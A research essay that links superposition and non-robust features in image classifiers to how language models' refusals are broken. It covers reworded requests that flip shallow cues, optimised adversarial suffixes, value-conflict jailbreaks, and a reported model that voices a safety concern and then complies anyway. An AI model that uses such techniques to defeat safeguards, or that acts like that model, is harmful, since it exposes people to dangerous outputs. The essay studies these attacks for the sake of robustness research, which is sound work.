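Suppose a layer represents concepts with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, along directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. Its activations h are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. To measure concept j, the next layer projects h onto v_j, which gives

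$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the concept's own activation. The rest is interference, the sum of every other concept's strength times its overlap with v_j. An overlap of 0 means two directions are at right angles, and an overlap of 1 means they are the same.

A network's "gibbon" concept might overlap with 2,500 others by only 0.02 each, positively for half and negatively for the other half. An ordinary picture might contain 25 of those others at full strength (a value of 1). Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving interference of about 0.02 × √25 = 0.1. The network can handle this by learning to ignore readings below, say, 0.3.

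Suppose an attacker nudges all 2,500 concepts by 0.02, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each nudge adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to the gibbon reading. Together they add 1.0, which brings the reading to full strength, although no other concept has moved by more than 2% of full strength. Random nudges of the same size would typically change the reading by only 0.02.

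This is the same arithmetic as in the panda attack, where many tiny changes to the input, each aligned with the weights of a sum, add up to a large change in the total. Superposition is another reason those weights exist, even for concepts unrelated to gibbons.

How much this helps the attacker depends on the perturbation set. Limiting the size of each nudge separately does little to stop the attack. If the limit is on total length, the 2,500 nudges have a length of 0.02 × √2,500 = 1, the same as switching on "gibbon" directly. The nudges still help the attacker because they don't change the right answer, whereas switching on "gibbon" directly would mean putting a gibbon in the picture.

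### Toy networks with a known number of concepts

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks and chose the concepts themselves. Each network receives the strengths of many artificial concepts, compresses them into fewer numbers, and is trained to reconstruct the original strengths. A final step sets negative results to zero. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first concept affects it. With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also alter the first output by changing the strengths of other concepts.

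The rarer the concepts are in the data, the more of them the network packs into each dimension. Elhage and colleagues attacked networks trained on concepts of varying rarity, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely following the number of concepts per dimension. They note that more training data need not help, because even with unlimited data of this kind, the network with the smallest average error uses superposition. They were hesitant, though, to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

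Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this with networks that represent 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for one dip when the network arranged its concepts in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. Gorton and Lewis did not expect the dip, but it makes sense if small overlaps cause the vulnerability, because a concept in such a pair overlaps only with its partner.

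They then tested the reverse effect by training new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both the networks' vulnerability and the number of concepts per dimension. The average interference between concepts was about twice as large in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. Many of the robust networks were also harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the concepts seems to matter as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but they needed attacks of 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

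Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in a real network only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 models that other researchers had adversarially trained to different degrees. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The more robust the ResNet18 model was, the smaller the autoencoder's error. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because densely packed concepts should be harder to reconstruct and they could not think of another explanation for the lower error.

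Even if that is right, it doesn't show that overlap caused the vulnerability. A network that has learned to ignore non-robust features has fewer patterns to represent, so it will have less superposition whether or not the overlaps helped an attacker.

Finally, they counted the concepts that attacks activate, which should be many if attacks work through many overlaps. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary picture activated 126 dictionary entries on average, and one attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. A weaker attack that takes a single gradient step activated 128, so if it also exploits interference, this count barely shows the effect.

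### Predicting the attack from the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they could compute the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to squeeze this evidence through m dimensions before it answers. To push the answer from a source class s towards a target class t within a fixed length, the best change to input i is

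$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

where v_i is the direction along which the network stores input i, and w_t and w_s are the directions from which it reads the two classes. The attacker should therefore change each input in proportion to its overlap with the line from source to target.

The arrangement of class directions matters even when the number of classes and dimensions is fixed. For example, two networks might each represent three classes in two dimensions, with the source direction at (1, 0) and the target direction at (0, 1), and differ only in the direction of the third class. In the first network, the third class lies halfway between the other two, at (1, 1)/√2. Its overlap with the line from source to target is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the evidence for it. In the second, the third class lies at (1, −1)/√2 and the overlap is −√2, so reducing the evidence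 for it strongly pushes the answer towards the target.

Projected gradient descent found attacks close to the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one, the agreement was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. High agreement is expected here because the network is linear, so the formula for the predicted attack is the network's gradient, and a method that follows the gradient should find that direction whether or not the concepts overlap. Two attacks without access to the gradient give more independent evidence. In the largest network, their agreement with the prediction was 0.79 and 0.55, under a smaller limit on the change.

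It is more informative to see what happens without the overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. Any change that altered the answer also altered which class had the most evidence. With more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
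|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

They also forced one class's direction to be orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

### Another explanation of transfer

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. In the superposition account, it is enough for the networks to arrange their concepts in the same way. Concepts that often occur together would often interfere if their directions overlapped, so training pushes those directions apart. If the data contain strong correlations of this kind, networks that start from different random weights end up with nearly the same arrangement. One arrangement may be a rotated copy of another,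 but rotation doesn't change the overlaps between concepts, so the best attack is the same.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing only the correlations in the data. When the concepts occurred independently, the arrangements differed from one network to the next, and 5% of attacks transferred. When concepts occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the concepts, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% transferred. An attack can therefore transfer without containing any pattern that predicts the target class.

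Highly accurate image classifiers may not arrange classes the same way each time they are trained. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a network that others had trained on 14 million images until it made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10. The order of the ten classes differed from run to run. In networks trained only on CIFAR-10, the arrangements had been similar, apparently because those networks tended to confuse the same pairs of classes.

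### From toy networks to photographs

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common design of image classifier, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. The narrower this layer, the more the directions for the classes overlap. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". They used the overlaps in the last layer to predict how each attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2/255.

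| Dimensions for the ten classes | Correlation of side effects | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, degraded images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Heavy overlap in the last layer clearly shapes the attacks, even without an explicit narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the network's effective dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

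The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed most of the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. Among pictures the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did improve with width. That is a fair inference, but the figures also mean that something other than overlap in the last layer makes the widest network fragile. It could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't manipulate, or non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they expect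 an attack to use whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

### Objections to the superposition account

Sceptics objected that the 2022 toy result was only a correlation. A network that has learned more concepts also has more fragile ones for an attacker to exploit, so vulnerability could rise with superposition even if the overlaps were harmless. Later experiments largely answer this objection for toy networks. In the task used by Stevinson and colleagues, the evidence for each class is unambiguous and a network with enough dimensions withstands every attack, so nothing in the data forces a network to be fragile. The objection still applies to photographs, where fragile patterns and overlapping directions probably occur together.

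Critics also objected that Elhage and colleagues compute the number of concepts per dimension from the squared size of the weights. In many networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple this number without changing any classification. Defenders replied that doubling the weights would ruin the toy network's output, because it uses the same weights to compress the list and to restore it. A second measure in the same work doesn't depend on the scale of the weights and gives broadly similar results. But the first measure can't be applied unchanged to ResNet18, because it does depend on that scale.

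The sceptics' most serious objection came from experiments with real architectures. If narrow layers force concepts to overlap, deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. A 2022 experiment found the opposite. One reply was that two networks with the same concepts and the same total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, however their layers are arranged. The counterargument was that each layer must still pass on the information the next one needs, and a narrow layer has fewer neurons to represent it. Neither side had measured superposition in these networks, and depth changes much else about a network, so the result is evidence against the simplest version of the account but is not conclusive.

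### Clean neurons and overlapping directions

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether networks use superposition as much as the field had assumed. Much of the original evidence came from neurons, the individual units of a layer, many of which seemed to respond to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. He retrained an old image classifier, InceptionV1, with modern design improvements, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job rather than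 two.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion. Owen Lewis, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a language model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two kinds of text, some about the biblical Gospel writer and some about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

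These findings conflict with the superposition account less than they seem to. The interference formula applies to directions, which can overlap in one part of a network while the neurons in another part are clean. Linsefors (2026) takes this view of language models in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. A transformer's neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, which read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Linsefors expects compression in the stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Llama 3 8B computes scores for 128,000 tokens from a stream of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for those tokens can't all be independent, even if the neurons are clean.

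Surveys of neurons could also miss interference that an attacker could use. They mostly examine strong activations on ordinary text, while the gibbon attack combines thousands of weak activations in a way that ordinary inputs never do. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the specialised blocks that a Qwen model was using for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. So the weaker activations contribute little on ordinary text, but this doesn't show what they would do if someone pushed them all the same way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needed to stay within that limit fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

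One of Cammarata's observations does count against the account. He trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the toy models, a network short of room packs unrelated concepts together, but the small InceptionV1 networks learned coarser concepts, using one neuron for all cars where a large network has separate neurons for many kinds. If real networks usually respond to a lack of space this way, shrinking them would blur their concepts and create less interference than the toy models suggest.

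### If compression is the cause

The two explanations of adversarial examples suggest different remedies. If a network is vulnerable because it relies on fragile patterns, it has learned the wrong things, and the remedy is to change what it learns. If compression causes the vulnerability, the network may have learned the right concepts but lack the capacity to keep them apart, so more capacity should help. In the toy task, a network with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1% accuracy under attack, and one with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%.

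But larger networks also tend to learn more concepts. Stevinson and colleagues point out that predicting internet text rewards a model for learning ever rarer concepts, and that sparse autoencoders need bigger dictionaries for bigger models. Without adversarial training, they note, larger models are only slightly more robust. A developer could instead train the model to overlap its concepts less. But Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, the model would unavoidably represent less, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one.

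None of these experiments measured a model's values, and most used toy networks or image classifiers, so applying them to a language model's values is an inference. A model might represent the harmfulness of a request well and have a robust tendency to refuse harmful ones, yet store both in directions that overlap with thousands of unrelated concepts. An attacker could then make the model comply without finding any flaw in the values it learned in training. If adversarial suffixes work this way, a successful one should weakly activate many concepts unrelated to the request, and it should lose its effect in a model that has the same concepts but more room to represent them. Extra room would help much less against a suffix that works through patterns that do distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

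## The argument from images to values, and where the analogy strains

The experiments on images and toy networks show several ways in which a classifier can be fragile. Getting from there to a language model's values takes a further argument, which people tend to state in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the conduct its developers approve of.
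2. Some of these cues are brittle. They predict approved conduct on the training data, but an attacker can reverse them without changing which conduct is right.
3. The model comes to rely on brittle cues.
4. Someone who optimises inputs can therefore reverse the cues, and the model's conduct with them.

Take a model that must decline harmful requests. One cue is deep: someone would be hurt. Many others are shallow, such as violent vocabulary, a furtive tone, or the format of a blunt one-line demand. People who write training examples tend to phrase harmful requests in similar ways, so the shallow cues also predict when the developers want a refusal. The terms from image research then translate like this:

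| Image research | A model that must decline harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Picture | The request, with everything else in the conversation |
| Correct label | The approved conduct, either declining or helping |
| Robust feature | Someone would be hurt |
| Non-robust feature | Wording, tone or format that usually goes with harmful requests |
| Perturbation set | Rewordings and additions that leave the request as harmful as before |
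| Adversarial example | An altered request that the model should still decline but helps with |
| Adversarial bug | A string that works only because of a quirk in one model's weights |

The toy case needed 10,000 weak cues because each was barely better than a coin toss. If wording is a better guide to harm, far fewer are enough. Suppose that half of all requests are harmful, that the model's judgement of whether someone would be hurt (the deep cue) is right 95% of the time, that ten shallow cues are each right 70% of the time, and that all the cues err independently. The most accurate rule adds up the evidence as log-odds, with ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the deep cue and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 for each shallow one. This rule is wrong on about 2.8% of ordinary requests, compared with 5% for the deep cue alone, so training will favour it.

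A typical harmful request has seven shallow cues pointing towards harm and three pointing away. The total is 2.94 + 4 × 0.847 ≈ 6.33, or odds of more than 500 to 1 that the request is harmful. If an attacker rewords it so that four of the seven cues point the other way, the total falls to 2.94 − 4 × 0.847 ≈ −0.45. The odds are now about 3 to 2 that the request is harmless, so the model helps, even though the deep cue still points to harm.

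### Whether refusal training rewards shallow cues

These numbers are invented, but researchers have tested whether real refusal training has this effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful requests while keeping the rest. For example, a request for help with breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. They then took a version of Llama 3 that refused very little and fine-tuned it on the original harmful requests, paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 3.6% to 100%.

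That figure alone shows little, because a model that sees only refusals in training can fit the data by refusing everything. But when harmless requests with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.4% of the rewrites. The refusal rate fell to 45.4% for loose paraphrases that dropped more of the original details, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate those details with refusing.

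*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests how this happens. It measured how strongly a training step on one prompt shifts a model's output on another. Training on toxic prompts had a particularly strong effect on the model's output for prompts that merely look toxic, and this effect lasted throughout safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in the training replies also make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they contain no explicit refusal.

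All of this is evidence of false alarms, but the argument depends on the opposite error, in which the model answers a harmful request because the request lacks the usual wording. A model that adds up its cues, as in the worked example, would make both errors. But a model could also refuse whenever it detects either real harm or suspicious wording. It would refuse some harmless requests, but it would still refuse a harmful request that had been reworded.

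Developers can also make shallow cues less useful. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless requests in the training data with 248 that closely resembled the harmful ones. The fine-tuned Llama model then refused 1.0% of a collection of school maths problems, compared with 95.8% when trained with the general set. But it also failed to refuse more harmful requests, between 2.1% and 8.0% on three test sets, up from between 0% and 1.4%. When two requests share their wording and differ only in harm, the wording doesn't predict which one is harmful, so training no longer rewards the model for using it. However, this works only for cues that the developers' examples happen to balance, and the image experiments revealed predictive cues that nobody can name.

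Another reason to doubt that the model relies on brittle cues is that non-robust features were much less useful to image networks trained without labels, which is also how a language model does most of its learning. The model could therefore learn a robust concept of harm in pre-training, and fine-tuning might add only a brittle link from that concept to refusing. The argument would then hold for the model's conduct but not for its understanding of harm.

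### Changes that leave the right answer alone

Readers can see every change to a text, but this matters less than it might seem, because concealment is only one of the rules researchers can impose on an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must alter a given picture imperceptibly. Others may change it visibly as long as its content survives, submit anything that looks genuine, submit anything that carries a required payload, or submit anything at all.

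One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright detector. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a strange border, so the pirate can make obvious changes to the picture as long as people can still follow the fight. Someone attacking a chatbot is in much the same position, because they have no onlooker to deceive and only need to preserve the harmful request.

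This freedom makes attacks easier, but it also weakens the inference from images. The failure on the panda is informative because the image changed so little that the network must have been relying on something fragile. If an attacker adds three pages of text, the model may fail for more ordinary reasons, such as losing track of a long input or misreading an instruction. A successful attack then shows that a bad input exists, but is much weaker evidence that the model was using non-robust features.

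Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why researchers can't easily restore the missing limit. With images, the limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. But a requirement never to produce certain harmful outputs applies to every input, so there is no obvious place to set a limit on the attacker's changes.

For many other requests, an added sentence does change the right answer. A question about dangerous doses of a common painkiller may call for a plain answer to a nurse and a very different one to someone who has just said they want to die. If true context would change a conscientious person's answer, a model that changes its answer has not erred. The attacker's context is usually false, but the model often has no way to check. It is then like the classifier in the toy theorem, which could not tell an unaltered B from a shifted A. If an honest nurse and a liar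 send identical text, better values will not let the model treat them differently, and the developer can only decide which error to prefer.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes robustness hard to measure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points to benchmarks that count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a successful attack. Some models reproduce such text without any attack, because their developers didn't train them not to. A high attack success rate against those models reflects their developers' choices and doesn't measure whether an attacker can overturn a value. Rando and colleagues add that many tests count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one.

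### Searching through text, one token at a time

Even if a brittle cue can be reversed in principle, an attacker still has to find an input that reverses it. With images, following the gradient nearly always works on an undefended network. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed slightly, so the gradient is a much poorer guide. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues reported that automated attacks typically had success rates well below 100%, even against undefended language models, and that human experts still did better than these attacks.

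The standard way to check an image attack for this kind of weakness is to remove the limit on how much it can change the image. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks fail without a lot of manual work. They conclude that tests using current attacks overestimate robustness, and cite work that reached a success rate close to 100% by combining hand-written prompts with automated search.

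The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack method fixed in advance produces some distribution of inputs, and that a defender can train on samples from it. An attacker who starts from the finished weights produces no fixed distribution to train on. The argument from images is therefore strongest when the attacker moves last and has white-box access.

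Rando and colleagues also describe a more hopeful view, though they have doubts about it. An image classifier must recognise guacamole and must never label a cat as guacamole. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, and can refuse whenever it is unsure. The toy theorem is consistent with this view, since a classifier that accepts more ordinary error can be more accurate under attack. For a language model, the extra error consists of needless refusals, and a model that declines most school maths problems has lost too much of its usefulness. Rando and colleagues add that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say.

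A classifier also gives a single answer, whereas a language model writes its reply token by token. The probability of a whole reply y₁, …, y_T to an input x is

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} f(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

so the model's values could in principle intervene at every token. Whether that helps depends on whether the harm takes one lapse or many. If a model needs ten steps to write out something harmful, and has a 25% chance of stopping at each, it finishes only 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6% of the time. But suppose that an agent takes 200 actions, any of which could do the damage, and each goes wrong one time in a thousand. The chance of damage is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

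Both calculations assume the steps are independent. Attacks tend to break that assumption in the attacker's favour, because the attacker's text stays in the input throughout and the model continues from what it has already written.

### Around a value or through it

An input can get a model to act against one of its values in two ways. It can bypass the value, so that the model either doesn't recognise the harm or recognises it without the value affecting what it does. Or it can make another of the model's values, such as helpfulness, outweigh the first.

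*Jailbroken* (2023) drew a similar distinction. It attributed some failures to mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities from pre-training extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. For example, a model may be able to read a request in a cipher but have learned to refuse only requests in plain language. It attributed other failures to competing objectives. For instance, a prompt may ask for a reply that opens with an enthusiastic phrase, a harmless instruction that training has taught the model to follow.

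An optimised input may get around a model's values without hiding that the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found distinct internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, and *HARC* (2026) found layers in which the two diverge, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière gives the fullest account of attacks that exploit a model's values in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025). He starts from the three norms that developers most often train into language models (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), which can conflict. In one of his examples, a student says that nobody will help them practise for a debating competition, and asks for an unhedged speech in favour of a repugnant position. Even if the story is true, the model can't give the student what they ask for without writing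 something hateful.

Millière thinks some well-known attacks that tell absurd stories work because models lack the ability to weigh norms against each other. He doubts that models just miss the absurdity, since plausible stories work too and models readily identify the absurd ones as implausible when asked. He borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that counts for something and what a person ought to do all things considered. A promise creates a duty of the first kind, which gives way if keeping the promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident. People can work out what they ought to do overall, but in Millière's view a fine-tuned model follows whichever disposition the prompt activates most strongly.

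Models that reason in writing before they answer may still lack this ability. When Millière tried his prompts on one such model, DeepSeek R1, in early 2025, it sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason explicitly about its safety policies. But o1, which was trained this way, failed to defend against 28% of attacks in a test that used the most effective known techniques.

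His diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. He gives examples of conflict attacks that work, but several also use role-play or fiction, which might be why they succeed. A cleaner test would use prompts that state the harm openly and vary only the competing reason. The R1 transcripts show that one model's written deliberation can fail to control its conduct, but they don't show how much better deliberation could get.

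Millière also compares models with people. Fraudsters exploit conflicting duties too, for example by posing as a colleague who urgently needs access to a file. An employee with time to think will ask what could go wrong and whether there is a safer way to help, so most successful frauds depend on pressure or distraction. Millière argues that AI systems don't have these limits on time and attention, so they could become more resistant than people. The comparison somewhat overstates people's resistance, because a fraudster can't compute gradients through an employee's brain or rehearse the call on thousands of identical copies of the employee.

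Whether a deeper character would help a model resist an attack depends on which of the two routes the attack takes. If the attack bypasses a value, strengthening that value does nothing. A model that does not recognise the harm in a request will not apply its character to it, and training on more languages, formats and disguises would improve recognition. If the model recognises the harm but does not refuse, it needs a stronger link between recognising harm and acting on it.

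A deeper character helps more when the attack works through the model's values, because the model already sees both considerations and only needs to weigh them well. But a richer character also gives an attacker more values to exploit. Three norms can conflict in three pairs, while ten can conflict in 45. A story about a user's grief or looming deadline can sway a model that cares about such things, but not an indifferent one. Developers can block this kind of attack for a particular harm by making the refusal absolute, but the model will then also refuse people who have good reasons to ask.

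An attacker can also influence a model's good judgement, because the model weighs norms in response to an input. Millière found that R1 could be led to write out forbidden material while deliberating about whether to provide it, and then decline to provide it.

### Whether values have to withstand every input

Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Many alignment researchers fear that an AI's values could fail in the same way, because an AI that searches hard for plans that score highly on its values may find plans that exploit errors in the scoring.

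The more plans an AI considers, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. Suppose it rates equally good plans with random errors of standard deviation 1. If it picks the best-rated of five, it will overrate that plan by about 1.2 on average. If it picks from a million, it will overrate it by about 4.9. Statisticians and decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. In practice the errors could be far larger, because some plans might manipulate whatever rates them.

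Advocates of shard theory, an account of how training forms values, reply that this misdescribes values. They regard a value as a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain situations, much like the definition of a value by conduct. On this account, values steer the agent's search for plans, and the agent does not search for inputs that maximise them. For example, a person who cares about doing well at school thinks about how to study, and doesn't look for the thought that would produce the strongest feeling of doing well.

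A thought experiment about two children illustrates the difference. The first wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. As he gets cleverer, he finds and exploits flaws in her judgement. The second wants to work hard. He has no reason to look for ways to fool anyone's judgement, including his own, and if he foresees that some train of thought would trick him into idleness, he has a reason to avoid it. The first child will behave well only if his mother's judgement is right about every plan he could devise, whereas the second will still mostly work hard even if his values are imperfect.

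If this is right, alignment doesn't require a model's values to be robust to every input. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* draws a similar conclusion from the image research. Image models are vulnerable to adversarial examples that wouldn't fool people, but they can still be reliable enough for real-world use, even on inputs unlike their training data. The essay suggests that AIs with alien motivations might similarly be safe enough.

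Critics have answered in several ways. One argued that the conflict remains but is hidden. Suppose that a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, and the AI's concept of a diamond differs slightly from hers. The AI finds a plan that it sees as an ingenious new way to make lots of diamonds, but that the programmer sees as exploiting an error. The AI can avoid inputs that it considers adversarial, but it uses its own concept to decide which those are. The critic added that the case against optimising for a rating applies mainly to simple ratings that never change. After a discussion, the two sides attributed some of their disagreement to unclear writing. The shard theorists explained that they object only to an agent whose main or only aim is a high rating, not to one that rates a few plans and chooses the best.

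Another critic asked how the second child got his values. During training, a developer might mistakenly reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. The AI's value would then steer its search very effectively towards pictures or quartz rather than diamonds. Shard theorists respond that values can lose many parts and still work, just as someone who no longer salivates at the word "candy" may still love candy. They are right about missing parts, but the critic is worried about an intact value aimed at the wrong thing.

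A third reply concerns agents becoming more reflective. People sometimes notice what their habits and feelings seem to be for, make that an explicit goal and pursue it deliberately, even in unfamiliar situations. An AI that did the same would be optimising for its own summary of its values, and that summary could be wrong in ways the original habits were not.

These exchanges are mostly about an agent's own search for plans. With adversarial suffixes, somebody else does the searching, and the shard theorists' argument is much less reassuring. Their example is a kind man who becomes abusive only in one holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away and try to change, but this works only while he decides where to go.

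A white-box attacker can run a private copy of the model, try a huge number of inputs and submit the one that works. The model's preference for avoiding such inputs doesn't affect the search, and the model can't inspect an input before processing it. The preference could still help when the model has some control over what it reads. For example, an agent browsing the web could leave a suspicious page unopened, but it can't choose whether to read a message that a user sends it directly.

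## Experiments on language models: what optimised suffixes act on

The text of an adversarial suffix reveals little about how it works, so researchers have trained suffixes for harmless purposes to see whether they also stop a model from refusing requests, and have measured how suffixes change a model's activations.

### Suffixes trained to produce lists and poems

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the feature hypothesis from images to language. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they conjectured that an adversarial suffix can be a pattern the model has learned to use. If so, a suffix trained to evoke a harmless pattern might also make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

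The researchers had Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 harmless requests, once as poems and once in numbered points, and used GPT-4 to remove anything harmful. The resulting data involved no harm or refusal. They then searched for one suffix that would make a model answer any request in verse, and another that would make it answer in points. Some suffixes were strings of real tokens, and others were "embedding suffixes", lists of numbers fed into the model in place of tokens. Embedding suffixes give the search more freedom, but a user couldn't type them.

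The table shows how often each suffix produced its format on 500 other harmless requests, as judged by people, and how often it produced a harmful reply to 520 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: format | Llama-2-7B: harmful replies | Mistral-7B: format | Mistral-7B: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Points, tokens | 86.8% | 67.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
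| Poem, embedding | 94.2% | 3.8% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| Points, embedding | 98.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Llama-2-7B gave no harmful replies without a suffix. The token suffixes for poems and numbered points controlled its style equally well, but only the numbered-points suffix overcame its refusals. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast with embedding suffixes, giving harmful replies 5.4% of the time for poems and 93.6% for numbered points. So whether controlling the style of a reply overcomes a refusal depends on the style. The Mistral figures are less informative because that model had weaker safety training.

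Zhao and colleagues also trained suffixes on harmful requests with harmful replies, then added them to harmless requests to see whether the answers had anything in common. One token suffix made Llama-2-7B answer 78.6% of harmless requests in bullet points and produced harmful replies to 77.8% of harmful ones. The researchers suspect that the search produced this suffix because so much of the harmful material was step-by-step instructions, but some suffixes had no style they could recognise. Another suffix, which tended to produce stories, produced harmful replies to 93.5% of harmful requests but a story for only 28.6% of harmless ones, so its success can't depend much on storytelling.

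### What the correlations measure

To explain why the two formats differed, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token, in three conditions. Call it H_p after the request alone, H_s after the suffix alone, and H_{p+s} after both. The Pearson correlation between two such lists is

$$\text{corr}(X,Y)=\frac{\text{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

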